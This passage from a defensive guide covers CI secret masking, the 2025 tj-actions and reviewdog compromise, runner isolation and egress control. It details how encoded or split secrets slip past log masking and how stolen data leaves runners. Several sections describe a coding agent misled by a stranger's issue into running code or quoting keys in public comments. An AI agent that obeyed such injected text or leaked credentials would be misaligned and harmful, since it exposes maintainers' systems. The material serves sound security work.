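Even a strict trust policy can't protect the release job's AWS credential if a step prints it in the log. Programs do this by accident, for example when a failed login command includes its settings in the error message. CI systems therefore mask known secrets by searching each job's output for them and replacing them with asterisks.

### How the runner masks a value

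On GitHub, the runner does the masking. Suppose the octo/widgets team adds a database to its demo site and stores the password, `maple-42-river`, as a secret for the release job:

1. The runner starts with a list of the secret values that the job uses.
2. When a step prints a line, the runner searches it for every value on the list.
3. If it finds one, it puts `***` in its place. "Login failed for octo with maple-42-river" becomes "Login failed for octo with ***".
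4. If a step obtains a new credential, it can add the value to the list, and the runner searches later lines for it too.

The list of values to mask starts with the job's stored secrets and its job token. GitHub's *Secure use reference* explains that the runner hides a secret only if the job uses it, so the triage job's runner wouldn't mask the database password, which that job doesn't use.

To mask a value, a step prints the command `add-mask` followed by the value, and the runner reads the command from the step's output. According to GitHub's *About workflow commands*, the step must mask the value before printing it anywhere else, and every job that uses the value must mask it again. A job can't pass a masked value to another job as an output, so GitHub recommends saving it in a separate secret store and passing only a reference.

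The runner also recognises some credentials by their format, even if nobody has registered them. GitHub's *Secrets reference* lists GitHub and npm tokens, database connection strings, several kinds of Azure key and JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), the format that OIDC tokens use. However, GitHub's security reference warns that a JWT created during a job will appear in the log unless the job registers it, so it is safer to register it.

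GitHub's list of formats doesn't include AWS keys, so the runner hides the release job's temporary AWS credential only if the login action or another step registers it.

An older version of GitHub's security guide said the runner also searches for common encodings of a secret, such as Base64, which represents data using 64 ordinary characters. The current reference tells maintainers to register Base64 and URL-encoded versions themselves, so they shouldn't rely on the runner to find them.

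Even an exact search can miss a secret, because a masker may receive a program's output in pieces. If the password is `maple-42-river` and one piece ends in `maple-4` while the next begins with `2-river`, neither piece contains the whole password. GitLab's *Continuous masking of masked variables above 4KiB* says that earlier versions of its masker occasionally revealed whole values for this reason. Draft code that GitLab published for a related feature tracks how much of a value it has matched and holds that part back until the next piece arrives. The code also looks for the longest value first. Otherwise, if `maple` were also a secret, the masker might replace it first and leave `-42-river` visible.

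### What the masker misses

Suppose the runner searches only for the exact text `maple-42-river`. Small changes to the password are then enough to get it past the filter:

| What a program does with the password | What appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Prints it unchanged | `***` |
| Encodes it in Base64 | `bWFwbGUtNDItcml2ZXI=` |
| Joins it to a username, then encodes both | `b2N0bzptYXBsZS00Mi1yaXZlcg==` |
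| Reverses it | `revir-24-elpam` |
| Prints it on two lines | `maple-42`, then `-river` |

Many programs log in to a web service by joining a username and password, such as `octo:` followed by the password, and encoding the result in Base64. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so putting `octo:` in front of the password shifts it within these groups and changes its encoded form. A masker that searches only for the encoding of the password by itself will miss this form. It can catch it by storing an encoded version for each of the three possible positions. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs*, written for users of the CI system Jenkins, warns that the masking it describes can miss a secret inside a larger piece of Base64 text and calls masking a secondary defence.

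Masking can also fail when a secret contains structured data. If the team stores the whole database login as `{"user":"octo","password":"maple-42-river"}`, the runner searches for that entire text, so a workflow can extract the password field and print it unmasked. GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure*, which documents a check in the company's code scanner, gives this mistake a severity score of 9.0 and recommends storing the username and password as separate secrets.

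The runner also fails to mask credentials that a job fetches without registering them. In *Working With add-mask and GitHub Actions for dynamic secrets*, Powell (2022) describes how he stopped storing his blog's deployment token as a GitHub secret and had the job fetch it from Azure instead. Because the token was no longer registered with the runner, it appeared in his logs for a few weeks before he noticed. GitLab reports that at least one customer repeatedly exposed tokens its jobs had obtained from other services.

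Short-lived credentials are more likely to be left off the runner's list of values to mask. A stored key is on that list from the start, but a job obtains a temporary credential while it is running, so some program has to add it.

When a secret's value is very short or common, the runner can mask unrelated text that matches it. In the GitHub discussion *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, a user found asterisks wherever "fortran" should have appeared. The user had recently stored a Docker Hub username as a secret, and the username was apparently the same word. Anyone who knows which word the asterisks replaced can work out the secret.

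Private keys usually span many lines. A masker that searches one line at a time can't find the whole key, so it has to treat each line as a separate value.

Some characters in a secret can also break the masker. Rundeck's *Password Exposure in Runner Logs* (2025) describes a flaw in the company's job-automation software, which used secrets as search patterns. A sequence such as `+++`, which can occur in Base64 text, made the pattern invalid, so the masking failed and the error output could reveal passwords and keys.

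### Why masking can't be complete

Adding common variants of a secret to the masking list helps with accidental leaks, which mostly use a few standard encodings. They can't stop a program that leaks a secret on purpose, because there is no limit to the ways it can transform the value. For example, it can encode the secret twice or replace each letter according to a private code. Anyone who knows the method can then recover the secret from the log. The attackers in the 2025 tj-actions compromise got encoded secrets past the filter this way.

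The masker can't solve this by decoding everything in the log. With a suitable key, any text of the right length can decode to `maple-42-river`, so the text alone doesn't show whether it contains the password. A program could also print the password one character per line, and to hide it the masker would have to hide every letter and digit in the log.

CloudBees lets administrators stop a build when its output matches a known credential format. This won't catch a disguised secret, but people are less likely to overlook an accidental leak when the build stops than when the log only shows a row of asterisks.

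A malicious program may not need the log to steal a secret. GitLab's *CI/CD variables* gives an example script that sends a secret to an outside server, and says reviewers have to catch such scripts before they run. Reviewers can't check commands beforehand if a coding agent chooses them during the job.

### How GitLab's rules differ

GitLab stores secrets as CI/CD variables. Its masking works in much the same way as GitHub's, but it has stricter rules about which values it will accept:

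| | GitHub Actions | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement text | `***` | `[MASKED]` |
| Stored values it hides | Secrets that the job uses | Variables set to "Masked", the default for new ones, or "Masked and hidden" |
| Limits on a stored value | Up to 48 KB; GitHub advises against structured data | One line, no spaces, at least eight characters |
| Values obtained during the job | A step registers them with `add-mask` | Experimental since March 2025 and off by default |

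GitLab's minimum length for masked variables makes accidental matches in the log less likely. But a maintainer can't mask a secret that breaks GitLab's masking rules, such as a multi-line private key. GitLab's *Prevent credential leakage by reducing masked variables restrictions* raises the same problem for service-account credentials stored as JSON.

On both platforms, exact matching misses a secret whose text changes before it is logged. GitLab's documentation gives the example of a shell that adds backslashes to a password containing square brackets, after which the masker no longer matches it.

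GitLab also offers file variables, which put the secret in a temporary file and give the job only the file's path. A command that lists all environment variables then prints the path instead of the secret. This prevents a common accidental leak, but a program can still open the file and print its contents.

### Who can read a log, and for how long

Anyone logged in to GitHub can read, search and download the workflow logs of a public repository. GitHub's *Using workflow run logs* explains that this requires only read access, which everyone has if the repository is public. Deleting a log requires write access.

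GitHub keeps logs for 90 days by default. According to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*, logs can be kept for one to 90 days in a public repository and for up to 400 days in a private one. A shorter period applies only to new logs, so if the database password turns up in last week's log for octo/widgets, changing the setting won't remove it. Somebody has to delete the log and also change the password, since a reader may already have copied it.

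Since 1 October 2026, the same setting has controlled how long GitHub keeps workflow runs, checks, and statuses. *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses* (GitHub, 2026) says these were previously kept for more than 400 days. In a public repository they now last at most 90 days. A team that discovers a leak four months later may therefore be unable to tell which run caused it, unless it has exported the records.

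Short-lived credentials may be easier to leave unmasked, but most have expired by the time anyone reads an old log. An attacker who automatically checks new public logs might still find one before it expires.

### What agents write outside the log

GitHub describes its masking as a filter for workflow logs. If the release job saves a settings file as an artifact or in the cache, and the file contains the database password, the password stays unmasked there. Some platforms filter more than GitHub does. RWX's *Secrets scrubbing* says its CI system tries to remove secrets, including OIDC tokens, from a run's results as well as its logs.

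Comments are a bigger risk for the octo/widgets triage agent, because writing them is part of its job. Suppose the team stores the model provider's API key as a secret, a tool fails, and the agent lists the environment variables to find out why. The command's output goes to the agent before the runner filters it, so the agent may see the real key even though the log would show `***`. If the agent then quotes the output in an issue comment, it sends the text directly to GitHub's API and the runner never checks it. Agents have already posted credentials in comments, and the same can happen with pull request descriptions and commit messages.

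A key leaked in an issue comment or commit message can also last longer than one in a log. People can read comments on a public issue without logging in, and the comments don't expire after 90 days, as logs can. A commit message becomes part of the project's history, so every developer who downloads the repository gets a copy.

An agent may also reword a secret as it writes. It could give the database password as "maple, forty-two, river", which a person would understand but an exact search would miss.

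Having a second job post the comment, as suggested earlier for triage, doesn't solve this. The second job doesn't use the model provider's key, so the key isn't on its runner's list of values to mask. If the agent's draft contains the key and the second job prints the draft while checking it, the key may appear in that job's log as well. The second job could search the draft for text in the provider's key format before posting or printing it. That check doesn't need a copy of the key and would catch a key the agent quoted by accident, but not one it had split in two or encoded.

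## The 2025 reviewdog and tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, an attacker altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a change has touched, so that it printed a job's secrets into the log. The code encoded the secrets twice, so the log's masking did not hide them. About 23,000 repositories used the action. The attacker had gained control of it by stealing three personal access tokens one after another, each from a CI job.

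The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the attack on `changed-files` as CVE-2025-30066 and an earlier attack on another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, as CVE-2025-30154. Most of the times below come from *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024, 02:39 | A pull request to a SpotBugs repository leaks a maintainer's personal access token |
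| 11 March 2025, 10:50 | The attacker uses that token to add a new account to the main SpotBugs repository |
| 11 March, 10:52 | The new account runs a workflow that steals a reviewdog maintainer's token |
| 11 March, 18:42 | The attacker points the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` at malicious code |
| 11 March, 20:31 | Somebody, probably the attacker, points the tag back at clean code |
| 14 March, 15:10 | A job at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs an altered version of `changed-files` |
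| 14 March, 16:37 | A Coinbase maintainer removes the workflow |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker points every version tag of `changed-files` at malicious code |
| 15 March, between 10:30 and 14:00 | The action goes offline |
| 15 March, about 22:00 | GitHub restores a clean version |

### Three stolen tokens

SpotBugs is a program that looks for errors in Java code. In November 2024, one of its maintainers was having trouble with a workflow and gave it their own personal access token. The workflow ran on `pull_request_target`. A week later, the attacker used an ordinary pwn request, opening a pull request that changed a build script, and the workflow ran the script with access to the token.

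The attacker waited three months before using the token. On 11 March, the new account pushed a branch containing a malicious workflow to the main SpotBugs repository and deleted the branch one second later. By then GitHub had started the workflow, which collected all the repository's secrets, encrypted them so that only the attacker could read them, and saved them as an artifact. One of the secrets was the personal access token of a maintainer who also worked on reviewdog, a project that makes code-review tools, and this token gave access to both projects.

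Workflows usually call an action by a tag, such as `v1`. A tag is a label for one commit (a saved version of the code), and anyone with write access can move it to another commit. Maintainers routinely move `v1` so that its users get the latest fixes without editing their workflows. The attacker used the reviewdog token to move `v1` to a malicious commit.

That commit came from a fork. GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository, so the attacker didn't have to open a pull request or add a branch to reviewdog. Unit 42 also found that GitHub's audit log doesn't record tag changes for organizations on the free plan.

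The altered reviewdog action was live for less than two hours, but a workflow in the tj-actions `changed-files` repository ran it indirectly, by calling another tj-actions action that called `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`. The malicious code leaked the personal access token of tj-actions-bot, an account the maintainer had for managing the project. With that token, the attacker could change `changed-files` itself.

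Investigators traced the compromise backwards, and some early theories were wrong. In *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025), Wiz first suspected reviewdog's practice of automatically inviting contributors to join the project, then corrected this when the maintainers found that the attacker had taken over an existing member's account. Wiz considered the reviewdog attack the likely source of the tj-actions token because the two thefts happened at about the same time. Unit 42 later described the link as confirmed, though its timeline doesn't include the time of the theft.

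### The attempt on Coinbase

There is good evidence that the attacker targeted Coinbase first. On 12 March, an account linked to the attack copied three Coinbase repositories, including agentkit, a framework that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. Researchers found a version of the malicious code that looked specifically for Coinbase's repositories, and a log showing that an agentkit job had run it. Coinbase confirmed the attempt and said it did no damage.

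The attacker's reasons are less certain. Coinbase had started using `changed-files` in agentkit only on 7 March, so Unit 42 suggests the attacker may have been watching the action's users for a valuable target. Omer Gil of Palo Alto Networks, quoted in SC Media's *GitHub Action attack initially set sights on Coinbase*, said the attacker decided on the wider attack after Coinbase had dealt with the first one. The timing fits, since the attacker moved all the tags 20 minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow. But nobody has explained why someone who had hidden carefully for months would print stolen secrets in public.

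Two other claims are also inferences. Unit 42 thinks the attacker deliberately broke GitHub's rules on email addresses so that GitHub would hide the accounts and their activity. Wiz believes the attacker speaks French and English and works European or African hours.

### What the altered action did

The program that runs a GitHub job keeps the job's secrets in memory so it can supply them to steps and mask them in the log. On Linux runners, the altered action downloaded a script that read this memory, picked out the values marked as secret and printed them in encoded form. The script could therefore print secrets intended for other steps, such as an AWS key, even though the action doesn't need one to list changed files.

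On a public repository, anyone who found the log could decode the secrets in it. Wiz's *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files supply chain attack* (2025) found no sign that the code sent secrets to a server the attacker controlled.

Harden-Runner, a StepSecurity product that monitors the network connections jobs make, exposed the attack because the download came from an address the action had never contacted before. Nobody had publicly reported the reviewdog attack yet. Khan, who later investigated Cline, drew attention to it on 16 March, five days after somebody had restored the clean tag.

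Sources disagree about how long the altered `changed-files` was available. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) puts the start at around 16:00 UTC on 14 March, but *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025) gives 16:57:45, which matches Unit 42's timeline. Wiz says the repository went offline at about 10:30 the next morning, while Sharma says 14:00. The exposure therefore lasted between about 17.5 and 22 hours.

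CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told users in its 2025 alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* to check all runs from the start of 12 March to noon on 15 March. That period includes the Coinbase attempt but, if Sharma is right, misses the last two hours of the compromise. According to SC Media, the project revoked the stolen token, added a passkey to the account and said it would stop using personal access tokens.

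### How many repositories leaked secrets

Only repositories that ran the altered version during those hours were at risk. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action in that period, of which 218 leaked secrets. That is about 4% of those repositories and just under 1% of the more than 23,000 that used the action. SC Media mistakenly reported that all the repositories that used the action had leaked secrets.

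GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted workflow runs instead. It started with 14,000 repositories whose workflow files had mentioned the action in the previous six months. Only 1,104 workflows ran during the attack, and 276 showed signs of the malicious code. Fifteen of those had no secrets to leak, leaving 261.

Both figures are probably too low, because the owners of 256 runs had deleted their logs before GitGuardian looked, and outsiders can't count leaks in private repositories. Still, the two companies used different methods and both arrived at figures in the hundreds.

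### Which leaked credentials kept working

GitGuardian found 603 leaked secrets, of which 466 (77%) were job tokens. The other 137 included personal access tokens, AWS keys, and Docker Hub passwords. Wiz also found npm tokens and private RSA keys.

| Leaked credential | When it stops working | What a thief can do after the job |
|---|---|---|
| Job token | When the job ends, or within 24 hours if something interrupts the job | Normally nothing |
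| npm token | On its expiry date, if it has one, or when somebody revokes it | Publish packages the token covers |
| Personal access token | On its expiry date, if it has one, or when somebody revokes it | Use any repository the token covers |
| AWS access key | When somebody disables or deletes it | Anything the key's permissions allow |
| Private RSA key | When every service that trusts it stops doing so | Log in or sign files as the owner |

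The attacker's method made the job tokens especially hard to use. Someone had to find the right log, decode the token and use it before the job ended, and GitGuardian thinks the attacker probably couldn't do this quickly or automatically. In Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs said that malicious code could pause a job to keep its token alive, but that this hadn't happened in this attack.

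While it was still running, the altered action could also have used the job token. In a job with write permission on contents, it could have pushed malicious code to the repository within seconds. The tokens' expiry limited the damage because the attacker printed them instead of using them immediately.

The Coinbase job leaked a token with write access to agentkit. Unit 42 found that the job had write permission for everything, so the leaked token was probably its job token. If so, the token expired when the job ended, which may be one reason the attacker did no damage there.

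By contrast, the attack on tj-actions depended on tokens that outlived their jobs. The attacker used the first SpotBugs token 95 days after stealing it, the reviewdog token nearly eight hours after the theft, and the tj-actions token two or three days later. Job tokens would have expired long before each of these uses. They also cover only one repository, so a token from a SpotBugs job couldn't have changed reviewdog.

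GitGuardian confirmed only about 1% of the leaked secrets, or roughly six, as still working when it tested them. Most of the rest were expired job tokens, and many owners had replaced their other credentials. But some of the 137 may have been valid even though GitGuardian couldn't confirm it.

### Nx and trivy-action

In its 2026 security plans, GitHub mentions two later attacks alongside tj-actions, one in August 2025 on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, and one in March 2026 on `trivy-action`, which runs the security scanner Trivy. GitHub sees the same pattern in all three: attackers target the CI system itself and steal credentials that have more permissions than necessary. It doesn't say which credentials the attackers used to get into Nx and `trivy-action`, or which credentials stayed valid after the jobs ended.

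In response, GitHub planned to let maintainers tie a secret to a particular workflow or branch, so that an unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. This could have protected the reviewdog maintainer's token at SpotBugs, because the attacker stole it with a new workflow on a new branch.

### Pinning an action to a commit

The usual defence against moved tags is to pin an action, which means naming the exact commit by its hash. Git calculates the hash from the commit's contents, so nobody can change the code and keep the same hash. van Kemenade (2026), in *Lock your GitHub Actions*, gives an example of a pinned action. The two lines below refer to the same version, first by tag and then by hash:

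```yaml
- uses: j178/prek-action@v3.1.0
- uses: j178/prek-action@44924fe9ef4a6f88253c4b6b1bf11c689d3ce53d # v3.1.0
```

Wiz says that users who had pinned `changed-files` were unaffected unless they switched to the malicious commit while it was available. GitGuardian examined 85,000 changes to workflow files that mentioned the action and found that only 30% pinned it to a hash. Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators require pinning and block particular actions (GitHub, 2025).

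A pin covers only the action the workflow names. Many actions are composite, meaning their steps can call other actions. If one of those steps uses a tag, the code behind it can still change. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30154*, the catalogue entry for the reviewdog attack, lists five other reviewdog actions that were vulnerable "regardless of version or pinning method" because they called `action-setup@v1`. For the same reason, tj-actions could have pinned the action its own workflow called and still lost its token.

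A hash also doesn't prove who wrote the code. GitHub's *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking* acknowledges that a pinned commit may come from an attacker's fork instead of the repository named beside it. A reviewer could easily miss this when one 40-character string replaces another.

Teams still have to update their pins, and an update can bring in malicious code. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has proposed only releases that are at least three days old. Both altered actions were available for less than a day, so the delay would help against a new malicious release that was removed as quickly. It may not help when an attacker moves the tag of an old release, since that release has already passed the three-day wait.

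### Locking nested actions

GitHub addressed the problem of nested actions with a lockfile. In March 2026, it planned to put the list of locked commits inside each workflow file, but developers commenting on the design asked for a separate file, as most package managers have. The finished version stores the list in `.github/workflows/actions.lock`. GitHub released it as a public preview on 14 October (GitHub, 2026) and announced general availability for its Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans two weeks later (GitHub, 2026).

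To use it, a maintainer runs a command that finds every action the workflow calls, including those nested inside other actions, and records the exact commit of each. GitHub then runs those commits even if someone moves the tags. The workflow file can go back to readable version numbers, as van Kemenade's did in November. When Dependabot proposes an update, it changes the lockfile in the same pull request, so a reviewer can see which commit will change.

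The lockfile is optional unless an administrator requires it. The maintainer of zizmor, a security scanner for workflows, argued during the design discussion that GitHub should plan to make locking mandatory because most users won't turn it on themselves.

The lockfile also fixes only an action's own code, not anything that code downloads while it runs, so a locked action that fetches a script from a website can still behave differently from one run to the next. GitHub warns that locking an action doesn't show that it is safe. If a maintainer creates the lockfile while a tag points at malicious code, every later run will use that code until somebody changes the lock.

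A lockfile made before 11 March 2025 would have kept the tj-actions workflow on the clean reviewdog code, so the attacker wouldn't have got the bot's token that way. The lockfile wouldn't have prevented the two SpotBugs thefts, because the attacker supplied the malicious code directly, first in a pull request and then in a new workflow. The newer checks in `actions/checkout` might have blocked the first theft, if the workflow used that action to fetch the pull request. For the second, SpotBugs could have kept the reviewdog maintainer's token in an environment that required a reviewer's approval. The attacker's workflow would then have had to wait for approval, and the branch it came from had already gone.

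## Persistent and ephemeral runners

Most of the job tokens leaked in the tj-actions attack were useless to a thief because they had expired with their jobs. Expiry gives less protection on a persistent runner, which serves many jobs, because an intruder who stays on it after one job can take the next job's token as soon as it arrives. An ephemeral runner serves one job, and then its owner destroys it. GitHub's own runners are ephemeral, but a self-hosted runner with the default setup is persistent.

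### Two jobs on one machine

Suppose the octo/widgets team connects a spare server as a runner and uses it for both of its workflows:

1. At 10:00, a stranger's issue persuades the triage agent to run a program, which starts a second process in the background.
2. At 10:03, the triage job ends and its job token expires. The background process keeps running.
3. At 10:30, the release job starts on the same server. It has a new job token that can write to the repository, and `actions/checkout` saves this token to disk.
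4. The background process reads the token and uses it before the release job finishes.

The process could also copy the release job's AWS credential. Giving the triage agent a read-only token doesn't help, because the intruder uses the release job's token instead. Stopping `actions/checkout` from saving the token doesn't help much either, because the process may be able to read the runner's memory, as the tj-actions code did.

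The intruder may not need a background process, because the triage job could alter a compiler in the tool cache, a folder of installed programs that later jobs reuse. The release job would then build the library with the altered compiler. The triage job could also change a script in a folder that both jobs use. GitHub warns that a job with access to Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, can inspect other containers on the machine and run commands in them. Some jobs also pass secrets on the command line, where other programs can see them in the list of running processes.

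If the team destroys the machine after each job, the background process and the altered files disappear at 10:03. The release job starts on a new machine with a clean copy of the compiler, so the triage job can affect it only through something stored elsewhere, such as the shared Actions cache or an artifact. An automated attack can still steal and use the triage job's own token within fractions of a second, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*.

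### The PyTorch research

In 2023, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan carried out this kind of attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Wiz's *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024) dates their disclosure to 11 January 2024.

PyTorch had connected persistent runners to its public repository. It apparently used GitHub's default approval setting, which required approval only for pull requests from people who had never contributed. The researchers became contributors by fixing a typo. They then opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow, and three of PyTorch's machines ran their code without approval.

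The code installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program on each machine and connected it to the researchers' own GitHub organization, so they could send the machines commands after the original job had ended. The traffic went to the same GitHub servers as PyTorch's normal traffic, so a firewall was unlikely to block it.

Next, the researchers waited for one of PyTorch's regular workflows to run on a machine they controlled, and took its job token from the project folder. The token could write to the repository, and they used it to delete the logs of their own runs and to add Stawinski's name to the title of a release, which showed that they could have tampered with the release itself. The token's expiry didn't limit them, because PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour and they could always take another.

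The researchers also wanted two personal access tokens that belonged to a weekly workflow. That workflow ran on GitHub's ephemeral machines, so they couldn't watch it from the runners they controlled. They used another stolen job token to push an altered script to a new branch and start the workflow there through `workflow_dispatch`. The workflow ran the script and gave them both tokens, which covered more than 93 repositories. A similar attack gave them AWS keys that could upload PyTorch releases.

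The researchers reported the weakness to Meta's bug-bounty programme on 9 August 2023. In October, Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had broken into a PyTorch runner earlier that year, and PyTorch had left its other runners exposed.

PyTorch later published its rules in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. PyTorch still keeps some test runners persistent to use its machines efficiently, and it avoids relying on repository secrets because an intruder on those runners could steal them. Release builds run on ephemeral cloud machines, each used for only one build. These builds start without a cache, which makes them much slower. Publishing takes an extra manual step because PyTorch doesn't store the upload credentials in GitHub.

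### Making a self-hosted runner ephemeral

GitHub introduced single-job registration for self-hosted runners in September 2021. When a team registers a runner with the `--ephemeral` option, GitHub removes it from the list of available runners after one job. The machine still exists, so the team needs its own automation to wipe or destroy it.

A just-in-time runner also accepts at most one job. The team's control program requests a configuration for that runner from GitHub and passes it to a new machine at startup. This keeps the credential for registering runners off the machine that runs the job.

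Teams with many runners can use Actions Runner Controller, which manages them on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across a group of machines. The controller creates a runner for a job and cleans up afterwards. In February 2026, GitHub announced the Runner Scale Set Client for teams that want to build their own system. The client handles communication with GitHub, while the team creates and destroys the machines.

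Destroying a persistent runner after every job does not replace single-job registration, because GitHub may assign the runner another job while it is shutting down, according to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*. GitHub also recommends copying an ephemeral runner's own logs to outside storage. Otherwise, destroying the machine also destroys evidence that the team may need after an attack.

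### When a new runner isn't enough

Registering a new runner with GitHub does not reset the machine it runs on. If the octo/widgets team registers a new runner for each job but reuses the disk, the altered compiler will still be there. Containers give less separation than virtual machines because they share the host's operating system. A job that can control Docker on the host may reach other jobs even if each has its own container.

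A clean disk also depends on a clean image, the template from which the team creates its machines. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) describes an attack on GitHub's own repository for runner images, which used a self-hosted runner. Khan gained access to internal GitHub systems and secrets. He thought he could very likely also have added malicious code to the images for GitHub's hosted runners, in which case every new machine created from them would have started out compromised.

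Jobs on a cloud machine can also get credentials from the machine itself. On AWS, a team can attach a role to a virtual machine, and programs on it can then get temporary credentials for that role from a local address called the metadata service. This is convenient if every job needs to download the same private files, but AWS doesn't check which workflow is running. If the octo/widgets team attaches its deployment role to the runner, the triage agent can use that role even without `id-token: write`, and the trust policy for OIDC tokens doesn't apply. Replacing the machine after every job doesn't help if each new one has the same role. The team should attach no role or a very weak one, block jobs from reaching the metadata service where possible, and let the release job get its access through OIDC.

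A runner inside a company's network may also be able to reach databases and internal websites that outsiders can't. A misled agent can use that access during its first and only job. To prevent this, the company has to put the runner on a separate network or limit the addresses it can reach.

### Persistence in the cloud account

An attack in November 2026 shows that a runner's short life can offer little protection once a job has powerful cloud access. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that, from 10 November, an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to test for write access to 61,764 repositories. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. The attacker's code ran in more than 1,800 of the repositories and stole credentials. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gives a later count of at least 1,970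 confirmed runs. Both counts exclude private repositories.

The attacker usually removed the malicious code and the workflow's logs within a minute. But by then the code could have used the job's cloud credentials to create a permanent AWS key, change an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, or add a federated credential to an Azure application. These changes remain after the runner has gone and the team has replaced every stolen secret, so somebody has to find and undo them in each cloud account.

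andreyex.ru's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, a Russian-language report of Aikido's findings, adds that the code also tried to take credentials from the metadata service on self-hosted runners. An ephemeral runner wouldn't have prevented that or the changes to the cloud accounts. A role that could upload the demo site but couldn't change keys, roles or trust policies would have prevented most of the lasting damage.

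### Limiting outbound traffic

Destroying a machine doesn't retrieve the data it has already sent. In July 2026, attackers used GitHub's disposable runners to attack other servers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Weaponize GitHub Actions Runners to Target cPanel and WHM Servers* (2026) describes how they added workflows to a developer's repositories and used these workflows to search the internet for vulnerable web-hosting servers and steal credentials from those servers. To limit this kind of misuse, GitHub or the runner's owner has to control the machine's network access.

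An egress firewall checks outgoing traffic and, with an allowlist, permits connections only to approved addresses. An allowlist would have helped against a May 2026 attack on `actions-cool/issues-helper`, a GitHub action that works with issues. According to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026), the altered action read credentials from the runner's memory and sent them to a domain the attacker controlled. Few projects would have had a reason to approve that domain.

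GitHub's 2026 security plans describe an egress firewall for its hosted runners that would sit outside the virtual machine, so a program with full control of the machine couldn't turn it off. The firewall would examine web requests as well as their destinations, so an organization could permit downloads from a site but block uploads to it. In monitoring mode, it would record which step and command made each request. In enforcement mode, it would block everything the organization hadn't approved.

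In March, GitHub set a target of six to nine months for a public preview. The preview mentioned earlier only records traffic, so a team that wants to block it still needs another product. In July 2026, StepSecurity extended Harden-Runner's blocking mode to GitHub's macOS and Windows runners. Namespace, which rents out runners, lets customers set an allowlist for them.

GitHub's separate package firewall only checks the packages that runners and coding agents download, if their owners have configured them to use it. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview for Enterprise Cloud customers on 20 October. It can block a known malicious package but isn't designed to stop a program that is already sending secrets elsewhere.

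Even a strict egress firewall has to let a job connect to GitHub. Namespace's allowlists include the necessary GitHub domains by default, according to its *Changelog #16*. Attackers can send stolen data through the same connection. Moazen and colleagues describe a 2026 attack in which malicious npm packages used job tokens to commit stolen secrets to the victims' own repositories. Jacobs reports in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware created new GitHub repositories to hold encrypted credentials.

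| Where a program sends stolen data | Would an allowlist of domains stop it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker's own domain | Yes, unless the team has approved it |
| The job log | No |
| A commit or comment in the victim's repository | No, but narrow job-token permissions might |
| A repository the attacker controls | No |
| Storage rented from Azure | No, if the list permits Azure's whole storage domain |

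Narrow permissions don't close the fourth route because a malicious program can bring its own GitHub credential. The last route exists because GitHub stores logs, artifacts and caches on Azure. GitHub's list of required addresses therefore includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, a domain that other Azure customers also use. A list of domains can't distinguish GitHub's storage from an attacker's, though a firewall that inspects whole requests might.

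### Warm caches and long agent sessions

An agent that fixes bugs may build the project and run its tests many times. The first build on a new machine takes longest, so the octo/widgets team may want to keep one machine for the agent, with its files and tools in place.

PyTorch's rules suggest one approach, in which the agent works on a persistent machine that never handles a release, and a fresh machine then checks and applies its patch. Keeping stored secrets off the persistent machine isn't enough, because every job still receives a token. In the PyTorch attack, tokens with write access gave the researchers a way to reach secrets on other machines. Each agent job should therefore have read-only permissions, and the machine should have no cloud role and no access to the internal network. Even then, an issue filed by a stranger could leave files on the machine that affect how the agent handles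 the next issue.

A safer option is to start every agent job from a new copy of an image that already has the dependencies installed. The agent gets most of the benefit of a warm cache, but its changes disappear with the copy. The team has to build the image from code it has accepted, in a job that strangers can't influence, and rebuild it when the dependencies change.

Long sessions can bring back the problem of persistent runners even on an ephemeral machine. If the agent handles 50 issues in one job, text or files from the first issue can affect the other 49, and the same job token stays valid throughout. The team can avoid this by starting a new job for each issue.

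If a task is too long for one job, the agent can save its patch and notes and continue on a new machine. The new job has a new token and none of the old background processes, but the agent can't assume the saved files are trustworthy. If a stranger's instructions misled the agent in the first job, the notes may repeat them and mislead it again in the second.

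## Job tokens on GitLab, CircleCI, Buildkite and other platforms

On GitHub, the octo/widgets agent gets a token with the same permissions whichever maintainer starts its job. GitLab bases the job token's permissions on those of the person who started the run, so the same agent doing the same task could reach far more of the company's code when an administrator starts it than when a new developer does.

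### GitLab's job token

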